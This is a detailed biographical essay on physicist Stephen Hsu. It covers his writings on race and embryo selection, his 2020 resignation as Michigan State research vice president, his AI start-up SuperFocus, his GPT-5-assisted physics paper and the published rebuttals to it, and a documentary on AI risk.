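Soon after Hsu started, Daniel HoSang, a political scientist at Oregon, emailed a few faculty members to warn them that Hsu was interested in projects with "strong Eugenicist overtones". He was also worried about what Hsu had written on race five years earlier.

In *Metric on the space of genomes and the scientific basis for race* (2007), Hsu treated each person's genome as a point in a space with one dimension for every gene. The distance between two genomes depends on how many of their DNA letters differ. People whose ancestors came from the same continent cluster together in this space. In one American study he cited, people's genetic cluster disagreed with their self-reported ethnicity in only 0.14 percent of cases. Hsu concluded that race is a valid biological concept.

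He then set out two hypotheses. Under the first, genetic differences between the clusters affect only superficial traits such as skin colour. Under the second, they also affect traits such as cognitive ability and personality. He wrote that scientists did not know which was correct, and that people have the same human rights either way.

The clusters show that many gene variants are more common in some populations than in others, but not whether the variants that raise a particular trait give any population a higher average. Hsu later updated the post with comments from Neil Risch, the geneticist whose study he had cited. Risch pointed out that a trait can be highly heritable within each group while the difference between groups is entirely environmental. He said that any explanation of group differences is speculation unless specific genes or environmental causes have been identified.

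Hsu's stated position was agnostic, but he did not treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. He called the first "the PC mantra" and social scientists' confidence in it "mainly wishful thinking". In a reply to a reader, he wrote that it seemed "quite unlikely" that the genetic differences affected only superficial traits. This may be why his critics gave little weight to his statements that he did not know which hypothesis was correct.

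In *My "controversial views"* (2012), Hsu answered the Lansing State Journal's article about him point by point. He repeated "I don't know" on group differences, adding that physicists demand more than 99.9 percent certainty before they claim a discovery and that speculation was unwise given the country's history with race. The newspaper judged his positions contested but within the mainstream of discussion among geneticists.

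The article also quoted his hope that governments would make embryo selection for intelligence free to everyone, because the gains from higher output and "decreased welfare and criminality rates" would outweigh the cost. Hsu said he had been discussing a possible future technology and that free access would be better than leaving it to the rich.

The argument resumed in May 2013, after Jason Richwine left the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over a dissertation on IQ and immigration. Some bloggers grouped Hsu with him. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, told Inside Higher Ed that people called both men eugenicists because their public statements seemed to favour eugenics. Mitchell also argued that scientists can't leave the ethics of their findings to others. Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-screening company four years later, replied that his project had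 nothing to do with selecting embryos, except that basic science might one day affect it.

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, said that studying the genetics of intelligence did not tie Hsu to other people's conclusions, but that researchers had a duty to consider how others would use their work. Michigan State defended Hsu, saying that any of its researchers was "entitled to full freedom in their research". He was already a vice president, but the university did not distinguish between that role and his role as a researcher.

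### June 2020

The campaign to remove Hsu began during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Its leader, the president of Michigan State's Graduate Employees Union, gave his account in Bird (2020), *With Friends Like These*. Other dates below come from a Wall Street Journal article that Hsu (2020) excerpted with his own comments, and from mmore500's document collection, *Informative Discourse Related to the #FireStephenHsu Matter* (2020).

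- 3 June: The Wall Street Journal runs an opinion article citing research on police shootings by Joseph Cesario, a Michigan State psychologist.
- 9 June: The university's email newsletter mentions the article.
- 10 June: During #ShutDownSTEM, a day on which academics stop work to discuss racism, the union posts a Twitter thread at 5:23 p.m. calling for Hsu's removal.
- 11 June: The newsletter's editors apologise "for including the item and for the harm it caused". Two petitions against Hsu appear, one from the union and one from faculty.
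- 12 June: Hsu replies on his blog. He also appeals for help to sue his critics, but soon deletes the appeal.
- 18 June: The student government votes for his removal and for an investigation into whether bias affected his decisions.
- 19 June: President Samuel Stanley, who had succeeded Simon's administration, announces that Hsu is resigning with effect from 1 July.

The signature counts come from Bird and three 2020 reports in the student newspaper, The State News: *Hundreds of MSU professors, GEU call to remove VP of research*, *Dueling petitions* and *Michigan State VP of Research Stephen Hsu resigns*.

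| Date | Union petition against | Faculty letter against | Petition for Hsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June, 9 a.m. | about 370 | about 300 | – |
| 16 June | 524 | 436 | – |
| 17 June, 11 p.m. | about 700 | about 470 | about 970 |
| 19 June | over 800 | – | – |

Hsu later said that the petition supporting him had more than 1,700 signatures. His supporters included the psychologist Steven Pinker, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in *Justice has no faction* that he had signed "after reflection". But on 17 June only about 90 of Hsu's signatories, or 9 percent, mentioned a connection with Michigan State, compared with 460, or 66 percent, on the union's petition. Neither side could verify its signatures, and Hsu said that a petition against him included a fake one from Corey Washington, who worked in his office and co-hosted his podcast.

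### The charges and the replies

Much of the evidence for the racism charge was blog posts about other people's research. In *No scientific basis for race* (2008), Hsu discussed a paper on inferring ancestry from DNA, and then differences in traits between groups. A 2016 post described a study linking the shape of the brain's surface to genetic ancestry, which the union called an echo of early scientific racism. Quillette's *On Steve Hsu and the Campaign to Thwart Free Inquiry* (2020) points out that the union condemned Hsu for summarising the study but not the laboratory that did it. The link between brain shape and ancestry is also not evidence of a difference in ability.

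In *Twitter Attacks, and a Defense of Scientific Inquiry* (2020), Hsu denied being racist or sexist and said that he did not endorse claims of genetic group differences. He had written in a 2018 post, *The Truth Shall Make You Free*, that "all good people abhor racism" and that human dignity does not depend on genetic uniformity. In a note added to that post, he said that any racist inferences were the reader's fault.

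The union said that Hsu had been "clear in his belief in innate group IQ differences". This overstates what he wrote, although he leaned towards that view in 2007. The union also took a 2011 post on standardised tests to mean that Black and Hispanic students were scarce because they were less able. In the post, Hsu argued that the tests predict how well graduate students will do, and he never mentioned race.

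Hsu's associations were harder to defend. In 2017 he gave an interview to Stefan Molyneux, a YouTube commentator whom the union described as a white supremacist. Hsu said that Molyneux was not controversial at the time, but Bird pointed out that the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, had monitored Molyneux since 2014. Hsu had also invited Ron Unz, a friend whom The State News calls a Holocaust denier, onto his podcast. Washington said that the episode did not cover those views and that he had not known their full extent. John Jackson, a historian of scientific racism at Michigan State, objected that Hsu had lent Unz the university's credibility, but did not accuse Hsu of sharing Unz's views.

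The union based its charge of eugenics on Genomic Prediction and on Hsu's enthusiasm for selecting embryos. He had told The Guardian that if the company could identify an embryo with an exceptionally low score for intelligence, it had "an ethical responsibility" to report it. Hsu rejected the label, and he had proposed nothing compulsory. But in his remark about welfare and crime, he went beyond giving parents a choice and argued, as the old eugenicists had, from the benefit to society.

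The sexism charge rested mainly on posts about James Damore, the engineer Google fired in 2017 over a memo that attributed the shortage of women in technology partly to biology. According to The State News, Hsu argued in one post that women were not incapable but that fewer of them were qualified for such jobs. Hsu replied that one of his posts explained the legal position and another compared the memo with an article in Stanford's medical magazine. Critics on Twitter also cited older posts, including one in which he called a woman a "modestly attractive blonde".

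The conflict-of-interest charge had the strongest evidence. The journal that published his group's 2019 paper on disease risk had to add a correction disclosing his interests in Genomic Prediction. The union said he had also failed to declare an interest when he published the height paper. Hsu did not address this in his 12 June reply. Such lapses are common, but his office was responsible for enforcing research ethics rules.

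### The police-shootings study

The union also accused Hsu of promoting and funding research that played down racism in police shootings. Cesario, David Johnson of the University of Maryland and three colleagues had published the study in 2019 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They spent more than 1,800 hours collecting data on the officers involved in fatal shootings in 2015. After controlling for each county's racial make-up and crime rates, they found that an officer's race did not predict the race of the person killed. They also reported no overall disparity against Black or Hispanic people. On his blog, Hsu described the conclusion as "no widespread racial bias in police shootings".

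The data could not support that conclusion because they covered only people whom the police had killed. What most readers want to know is how likely a person of a given race is to be shot in an encounter with the police:

P(shot | race) = P(race | shot) × P(shot) / P(race)

The study measured P(race | shot), the racial make-up of the people killed. Calculating the other two terms requires data on encounters in which nobody was shot, and there is no complete national record of those.

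Suppose, for example, that white officers confront 900 white and 100 Black people and fatally shoot 9 of the white people and 3 of the Black people. Black officers confront 300 white and 100 Black people and fatally shoot 3 of the white people and 1 of the Black people. The white officers shot 3 percent of the Black people they confronted and 1 percent of the white people, while the Black officers shot 1 percent of each. But a quarter of the dead are Black in both cases, so the officer's race would seem to make no difference if we looked only at the deaths.

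Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo, political scientists at Princeton, challenged the study's inferences in January 2020. Cesario and Johnson published a correction in April and asked for a retraction on 6 July, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020). In *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”* (2020), Cesario and Johnson said that their data and statistics were valid for the narrower question they had tested, but that they had been "careless" about what followed from the results. They also said that commentators were still misusing the paper to argue that Black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot.

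They added that Black Americans are shot more often than their share of the population would predict, but that in the 90 to 95 percent of cases where the person posed an immediate threat, they are not shot more often than estimates of violent crime would predict. Researchers disagree about which comparison is right. If the crime estimates are based on arrests, any bias in arrests also affects the second comparison.

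Conservative publications said the two psychologists had given in to political pressure. The psychologists' first statement named Heather Mac Donald, who had written the June opinion article, as one of those misusing the work. Two days later they removed her name and said politics had nothing to do with their decision to retract. Cesario told Retraction Watch, for its follow-up *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020), that Hsu's office had helped pay for a shooting simulator for other research and contributed nothing to the retracted paper. So the union was wrong if it meant that Hsu had funded this study. He had promoted it, and in his summary he claimed more than the data could show, though the original paper contained much the same mistake.

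### Two accounts of the campaign

Hsu's defenders often say he lost his post because of the study. The College Fix's *Scholar forced to resign over study that found police shootings not biased* calls it the "main thrust" of the campaign. The timing gives this some support, since the union acted the day after the newsletter item. But Acacia Ackles, the union's vice president, told the same publication that there were several causes and that dozens of people had come forward with their own experiences of Hsu. Bird traces the campaign to discussions planned for #ShutDownSTEM among people who had complained about Hsu before. Stanley's apology to the campus, made by 15 June, was for the Molyneux interview. The study probably added to the anger, but the union also had many other complaints.

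Hsu said that a "Twitter mob" wanted to suppress research it disliked. The union said that academic freedom was not at issue, because it was asking Michigan State to remove him only from his administrative post, not from his professorship.

Tenure is meant to let professors publish unpopular views without losing their jobs, and the university would have needed a long dismissal process to remove Hsu from the physics department. As vice president, however, he was an at-will employee, so Stanley could remove him without notice or a reason. Hsu told Washington that he agreed with the union on one point, that a vice president for research does not have quite the same freedom of speech as other professors.

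People disagreed about whether Stanley should have used that power. The union argued that someone with Hsu's views could not be trusted to direct research money or help recruit Black and Hispanic scholars. Jackson added that an official in charge of research integrity should set an example of careful scholarship. Cesario, by contrast, said that administrators especially should be free to follow the data. The union's position also had the awkward implication that a vice president for research could not publicise some of the university's own published work. Ackles told The College Fix that an administrator who shared views like those in the police study was acting against the university's statements supporting the protests.

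Hsu said that nobody had accused him of bias in hiring or promotion in eight years. Ackles said that people had kept quiet for fear of retaliation, and Hsu said the same of some of his own supporters. The student government wanted an investigation, and Hsu also thought that the university should have established the facts first. By his account it never did, so nobody found out whether his views had affected any grants or appointments.

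Stanley gave a different reason for the change in Michigan State University's *Statement on resignation of Stephen Hsu* (2020). He supported the faculty's academic freedom but said that when senior administrators speak out, "they are viewed as speaking for the university as a whole", so their statements should leave no doubt about the university's commitment to the success of faculty, staff and students. Quillette objects that administrators often disagree with one another, so they can't all be speaking for the university. That is true, but Stanley was describing how people perceive them. Michigan State would find it harder to explain why it defended Hsu in 2013 simply as a researcher, when many of the same objections were already public.

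The Wall Street Journal reported that Stanley had asked Hsu to resign. In his resignation post, Hsu wrote that he had agreed because he served "at the pleasure of the President". He made clear that he disagreed with the decision, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *#FireStephenHsu* quotes him as saying he feared for the university's reputation. In *Selection of Interim Vice President for Research and Innovation* (2020), the university put forward Doug Gage, an assistant vice president in the same office, to take over on 1 July. Hsu went back to the physics department, where he kept his tenured chair.

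## SuperFocus and the path to writing about AI

AI was a side interest of Hsu's long before it became his business. He started a blog, Information Processing, in 2004, and most of the posts his critics collected in 2020 came from it. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, but the interview was about genetics.

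Hsu brought the subjects together in two essays for the science magazine Nautilus. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) argued that thousands of gene variants each have a small effect on intelligence, so a person with the favourable version of all of them might score about 100 standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of over 1,000, if the scale were still meaningful at that level.

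*Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (2015) also discussed AI. Experts surveyed at the time expected machines to reach human ability by about 2050, but Hsu thought they were overconfident. He argued that creating intelligence means searching an almost endless space of possible programs for the few that think, and that people underestimate the difficulty because they see intelligence all around them. Evolution's search took billions of years. He expected genetic engineering to be producing cleverer people by mid-century. They would build better machines, which would help geneticists improve people further, so humans would not be left behind.

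Capable AI has instead arrived before large genetic gains in human intelligence. Researchers without any genetic enhancement built it within a few years by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, while embryo selection still offers a gain of only a few IQ points.

In 2019 Hsu and his colleague Corey Washington started the podcast Manifold, and Hsu later added a Substack newsletter. His view of AI's pace has changed since then. In 2023 he told the podcast *Conversations on Applied AI* that it was "not clear" whether the next few years' models would be enormously better. By late 2025, in the newsletter post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he expected them to become more and more like autonomous research agents. He now also argues for slowing AI down, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors and so speeds up its own progress. According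 to the topic list for Azhar's 2025 podcast episode *The difference between early and late AI adopters*, Hsu has also discussed how Chinese city mayors behave like "mini CEOs" and how the AI company DeepSeek was not part of the government.

### SuperFocus

Hsu's AI company, SuperFocus, is based in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its chief executive and co-founder, Tushar Sheth, is an engineer and lawyer who worked on policy in the Obama White House. DBusiness' company profile *SuperFocus* and Robinson's *Save $10-20K in Bookkeeping Fees With Puzzle* (2023) both date the founding to 2020. But in the 2023 interview Hsu said that Sheth had prompted the venture "almost a year ago", shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Perhaps the company existed for two years before it turned to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

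Sheth wanted to build an AI tutor for children. He and Hsu decided they first had to deal with hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make fluent statements that are false or unsupported. An LLM learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, so it learns what a plausible answer looks like. It can give a believable price for a flight from Minneapolis to New York without having looked anything up. Hsu knew some of OpenAI's founders and told them that next-word prediction would never fix hallucination. They told him to wait for GPT-4. GPT-4 hallucinated less, but by Hsu's account it was still far from the 99 percent accuracy that businesses need.

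SuperFocus uses the LLM for its command of language and keeps the facts in a separate memory, which the customer supplies and approves. Hsu's favourite illustration is a phone company whose customer asks, "Can I use this plan in Italy, and what will it cost me?" The system handles the question roughly like this:

1. A small LLM works out what the customer wants to know, which is the roaming terms for Italy on a particular plan.
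2. The software searches the memory and finds the entry for that plan, which says that data and roaming in Italy are unlimited and included.
3. Ordinary code writes a prompt containing both the question and the entry.
4. An LLM turns the entry into a reply: yes, the plan works in Italy, at no extra charge.
5. Another LLM checks that the reply is appropriate and answers the question.

If the memory contains nothing relevant, the system is supposed to tell the customer so and ask them to rephrase. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model further on a company's documents. The model becomes more familiar with the subject but can still invent a price.

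Hsu thinks the method suits customer service because the subject matter is limited. He guesses that people have only ever asked around a thousand different questions about any one smartphone. Staff could write good answers to all of them in a few days. A keyword search might miss the right answer if the customer used unexpected words, whereas an LLM can recognise the same question in fifty different wordings.

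The general technique, which researchers at Facebook named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, is now standard. Hsu said in 2023 that SuperFocus had filed for patents, but he regarded the engineering as the real barrier to competitors. For example, a voice system has to reply within a couple of seconds, and each extra step makes the caller wait longer.

The founders told DBusiness that their system had answered college textbook questions with 100 percent accuracy. DBusiness publishes such information without verifying it, and the profile doesn't give the number of questions or identify who marked the answers. The number matters because a system that answers 100 questions perfectly could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. It would need to answer roughly 300 questions without a mistake for us to be reasonably sure that it meets Hsu's own 99 percent standard.

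Customers' questions are also harder than textbook questions. In the Italian example, the system could find the entry for a similar plan instead of the right one, or the right entry could be out of date. If the answer depends on two entries, such as the plan and a discount that excludes roaming, the LLM may combine them badly. The final check might miss these errors, because the checker is also an LLM and can't correct a memory that is wrong.

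In 2023 Hsu spoke of pilot projects and of talks with "some very big call center companies", but named none of them. He mentioned Verizon often, but explained that it was only an example. Each project still needed its own engineering. The company had about ten employees and had raised millions of dollars. According to Sheth's speaker biography for the Embedded Vision Summit, it is a seed-stage start-up, still at the earliest round of outside investment, and its backers include Cercano Management, Trust Ventures and Metaplanet.

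Another investor is a fund in the Philippines, where, Hsu said, call centres bring in 8 percent of national income and the government was already worried. He cited a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by roughly 15 percent, and guessed that specialised tools like his could double that gain. His guess was generous, since the assistant in the study was already specialised. In 2025 he told Azhar that AI agents could take over 80 to 90 percent of calls to call centres. According to an automated summary of the episode, he also said that very few workers had yet been replaced, partly because the managers who would have to adopt the technology have built their careers on managing people.

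### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

Hsu also used LLMs in his own research. In 2014 he and Chiu Man Ho published a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics, and in 2025 he tested how well several models understood it. He says GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly and then suggested a new way to attack the problem. This led to *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu 2025), which Physics Letters B accepted.

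Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state, Ψ, and an operator called the Hamiltonian, H, determines how the state changes. Normally H does not depend on Ψ. As a result, any two possible states can be added together, and each part of the sum evolves as if the other were not there. Physicists call this linearity, and nobody knows whether it is exact. A slight dependence of H on Ψ might explain why we never see large objects in two places at once. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed theories of this kind. A simple example adds the term

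N = λ⟨O⟩O

where O is a measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average in the current state and λ sets the strength of the effect.

To obey relativity, such a theory must make physical predictions that don't depend on how spacetime is sliced into successive moments. If two events are too far apart for light to pass between them, relativity gives them no fixed order, and observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. These observers slice spacetime differently, but the slicing is only a choice of description.

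GPT-5 suggested testing this with a formulation of quantum field theory that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s. A slice is like a flexible sheet, and their equation gives the change in Ψ when the sheet moves forward slightly at a single point. Moving it at x and then at a distant point y produces the same sheet as moving it at y and then at x, so both orders must also produce the same state. With the nonlinear term included, this requires

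[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the other. The term δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x caused by moving the sheet at y. In ordinary quantum field theory N is zero, so the condition reduces to [H(x), H(y)] = 0. That equation holds because of microcausality, the rule that operators at two points commute (their order makes no difference) if light can't travel between the points.

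Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. Weinberg's passes, provided that microcausality holds. A variant in which N at each point depends on averages over a whole region fails, because moving the sheet at y immediately changes N at x. A 2022 model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran also fails. This is more surprising because they designed it to respect relativity, making N at each point depend only on events whose light could already have reached that point. Hsu also argued that microcausality itself can't be relied on once the evolution is nonlinear, which puts Weinberg's theory in doubt too.

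### Oppenheim, Diósi and Hsu's replies

Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted the paper as a milestone. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded with a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). At first he considered the paper correct but unnecessary, because physicists had known for 35 years that nonlinear quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity. He updated the post on 7 December, after deciding that the paper tested for the wrong thing.

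Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a theory can be perfectly linear and still fail the test if its Hamiltonian is nonlocal, meaning that it directly links distant points. His argument comes down to this:

| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | passes | fails |
| Nonlinear theory | passes, given microcausality | fails |

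The outcome is the same whether or not the theory is linear. He says the test misses entanglement, the quantum link that makes measurements on separated particles agree or disagree more often than chance allows. Suppose Alice and Bb each hold one of a pair of entangled particles whose spins are always opposite. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a Weinberg term based on his particle's average spin, which is zero before anyone measures, so the term vanishes. If Alice then finds her particle spin-up, Bob's must be spin-down. Its average spin is now −1, so the term switches on at once, however far away Bob is. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had used entanglement in this way around 1990 to show that nonlinear theories permit faster-than-light signals.

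Hsu replied in the blog's comments, signing himself "Steve". He agreed that earlier work made nonlinear theories look very difficult, but said the question still deserved a closer look using quantum field theory. He also pointed to the Kaplan–Rajendran result as a sign that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was partly sympathetic. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri called GPT-5's idea neat and the Kaplan–Rajendran result potentially the most important in the paper, but doubted the argument about microcausality. He also raised an objection based on 1990s work by Torre and Varadarajan, which showed that evolving a quantum field between arbitrary slices does not generally work in the usual mathematical setting. Hsu gave what seems a fair reply, that their result concerns the total change between distant slices, whereas his test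 concerns tiny steps.

In February 2026, the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi made a different objection in his *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*. Oppenheim had said that the test was the wrong one, but Diósi (2026) accepts it and says that Hsu got the wrong answer. He argues that although a nonlinear theory has no single evolution operator that works for every starting state, each starting state has an ordinary operator of its own, and applying it to the fields preserves microcausality. Weinberg's local theory therefore passes the test. Diósi adds that Hsu misread the earlier work. By his account, the instant entanglement in the 2014 paper arose because its nonlinear term was already nonlocal, while Gisin's signals need particles that are entangled from the start and a measurement that collapses their state.

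Diósi and Oppenheim also disagree with each other. Oppenheim says that Weinberg's theory violates relativity, whereas Diósi says that it allows faster-than-light effects but that its equation still has the form relativity requires. Their disagreement depends largely on whether measurement counts as part of the theory, since the equation describes only what happens between measurements. Both reject Hsu's argument for his conclusion about Weinberg's theory, but Diósi's objection is more directly damaging because it removes the step on which that conclusion rests.

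Diósi thanks Hsu for a "helpful correspondence", but Hsu does not seem to have published a reply. In September Diósi expanded the argument into a general proof with worked examples, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026). Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, already describe Hsu's analysis as "rebutted". Their nonlinear theory of gravity also depends only on each point's past. They argue that it passes the slicing test because moving the sheet at y can't alter the past of x. Their theory defines the state differently from Kaplan and Rajendran's, but the argument casts some doubt on the result that Hsu and Kajuri valued most.

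### How much credit for GPT-5

In the preprint's acknowledgements, Hsu wrote that he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". After the journal had accepted the paper, he wrote that its main idea "originated de novo from GPT-5" and that he had used the models extensively for calculations and to generate the finished text. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, noted that a reader who saw only the preprint would not have guessed that an AI had supplied the central idea. Woit replied that Hsu, as an AI entrepreneur, had a motive to promote the story that AI can now do theoretical physics. Still, people know about GPT-5's role only because Hsu told them, and Oppenheim praised him for that.

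Hsu had one model propose a step and another check it, and he brought in DeepSeek and Grok for the last rounds. On his podcast, in *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, he compares an LLM to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague" and describes a fruitless detour into another branch of field theory. He also warned that non-experts using AI in frontier research would produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output", according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. His own paper suggests that experts are at risk too. Oppenheim asked three leading models to review it, and none noticed the problem until he pointed it out.

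AI has since done much more than suggest an approach. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports a formula for the behaviour of gluons that one model proposed and another proved. *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig crediting GPT-6 Astra with leading a proof in his field.

### Machine God

Hsu's latest AI project is a feature-length documentary, *Machine God*, made with John Greer, a writer and former start-up founder, and Lei Huang, an AI researcher and ethnographer. According to its page on Manifund, a charitable fundraising site, the film is meant to capture the mood around advanced AI just before machines match people at most mental work. The makers particularly want "elites and people in power" to understand existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) as well as the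 threat to jobs.

The film explains recursive self-improvement and gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control without a machine revolt as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Many of the interviewees have spent years warning about AI. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute whose investment firm, Metaplanet, backs SuperFocus. The economist Robin Hanson, who is much less worried, also appears, as does Scott Aaronson, who signed the petition for Hsu in 2020.

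Hsu and his colleagues discuss the film in *Machine God*, an episode of Manifold with sections on a "pause plea" and on why AI should slow down. The episode's notes also advertise jobs at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for the leading AI labs.

The filmmakers funded the shoot themselves, then sought donations for sound, colour and editing. They say that if the film fails, the most likely reason will be that too few people watch it. Austin Chen, commenting on the funding page, welcomed Hsu's involvement but also worried that a film made up largely of interviews would draw too few viewers. By August 2026 the filmmakers had finished the main filming and submitted a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW festivals.
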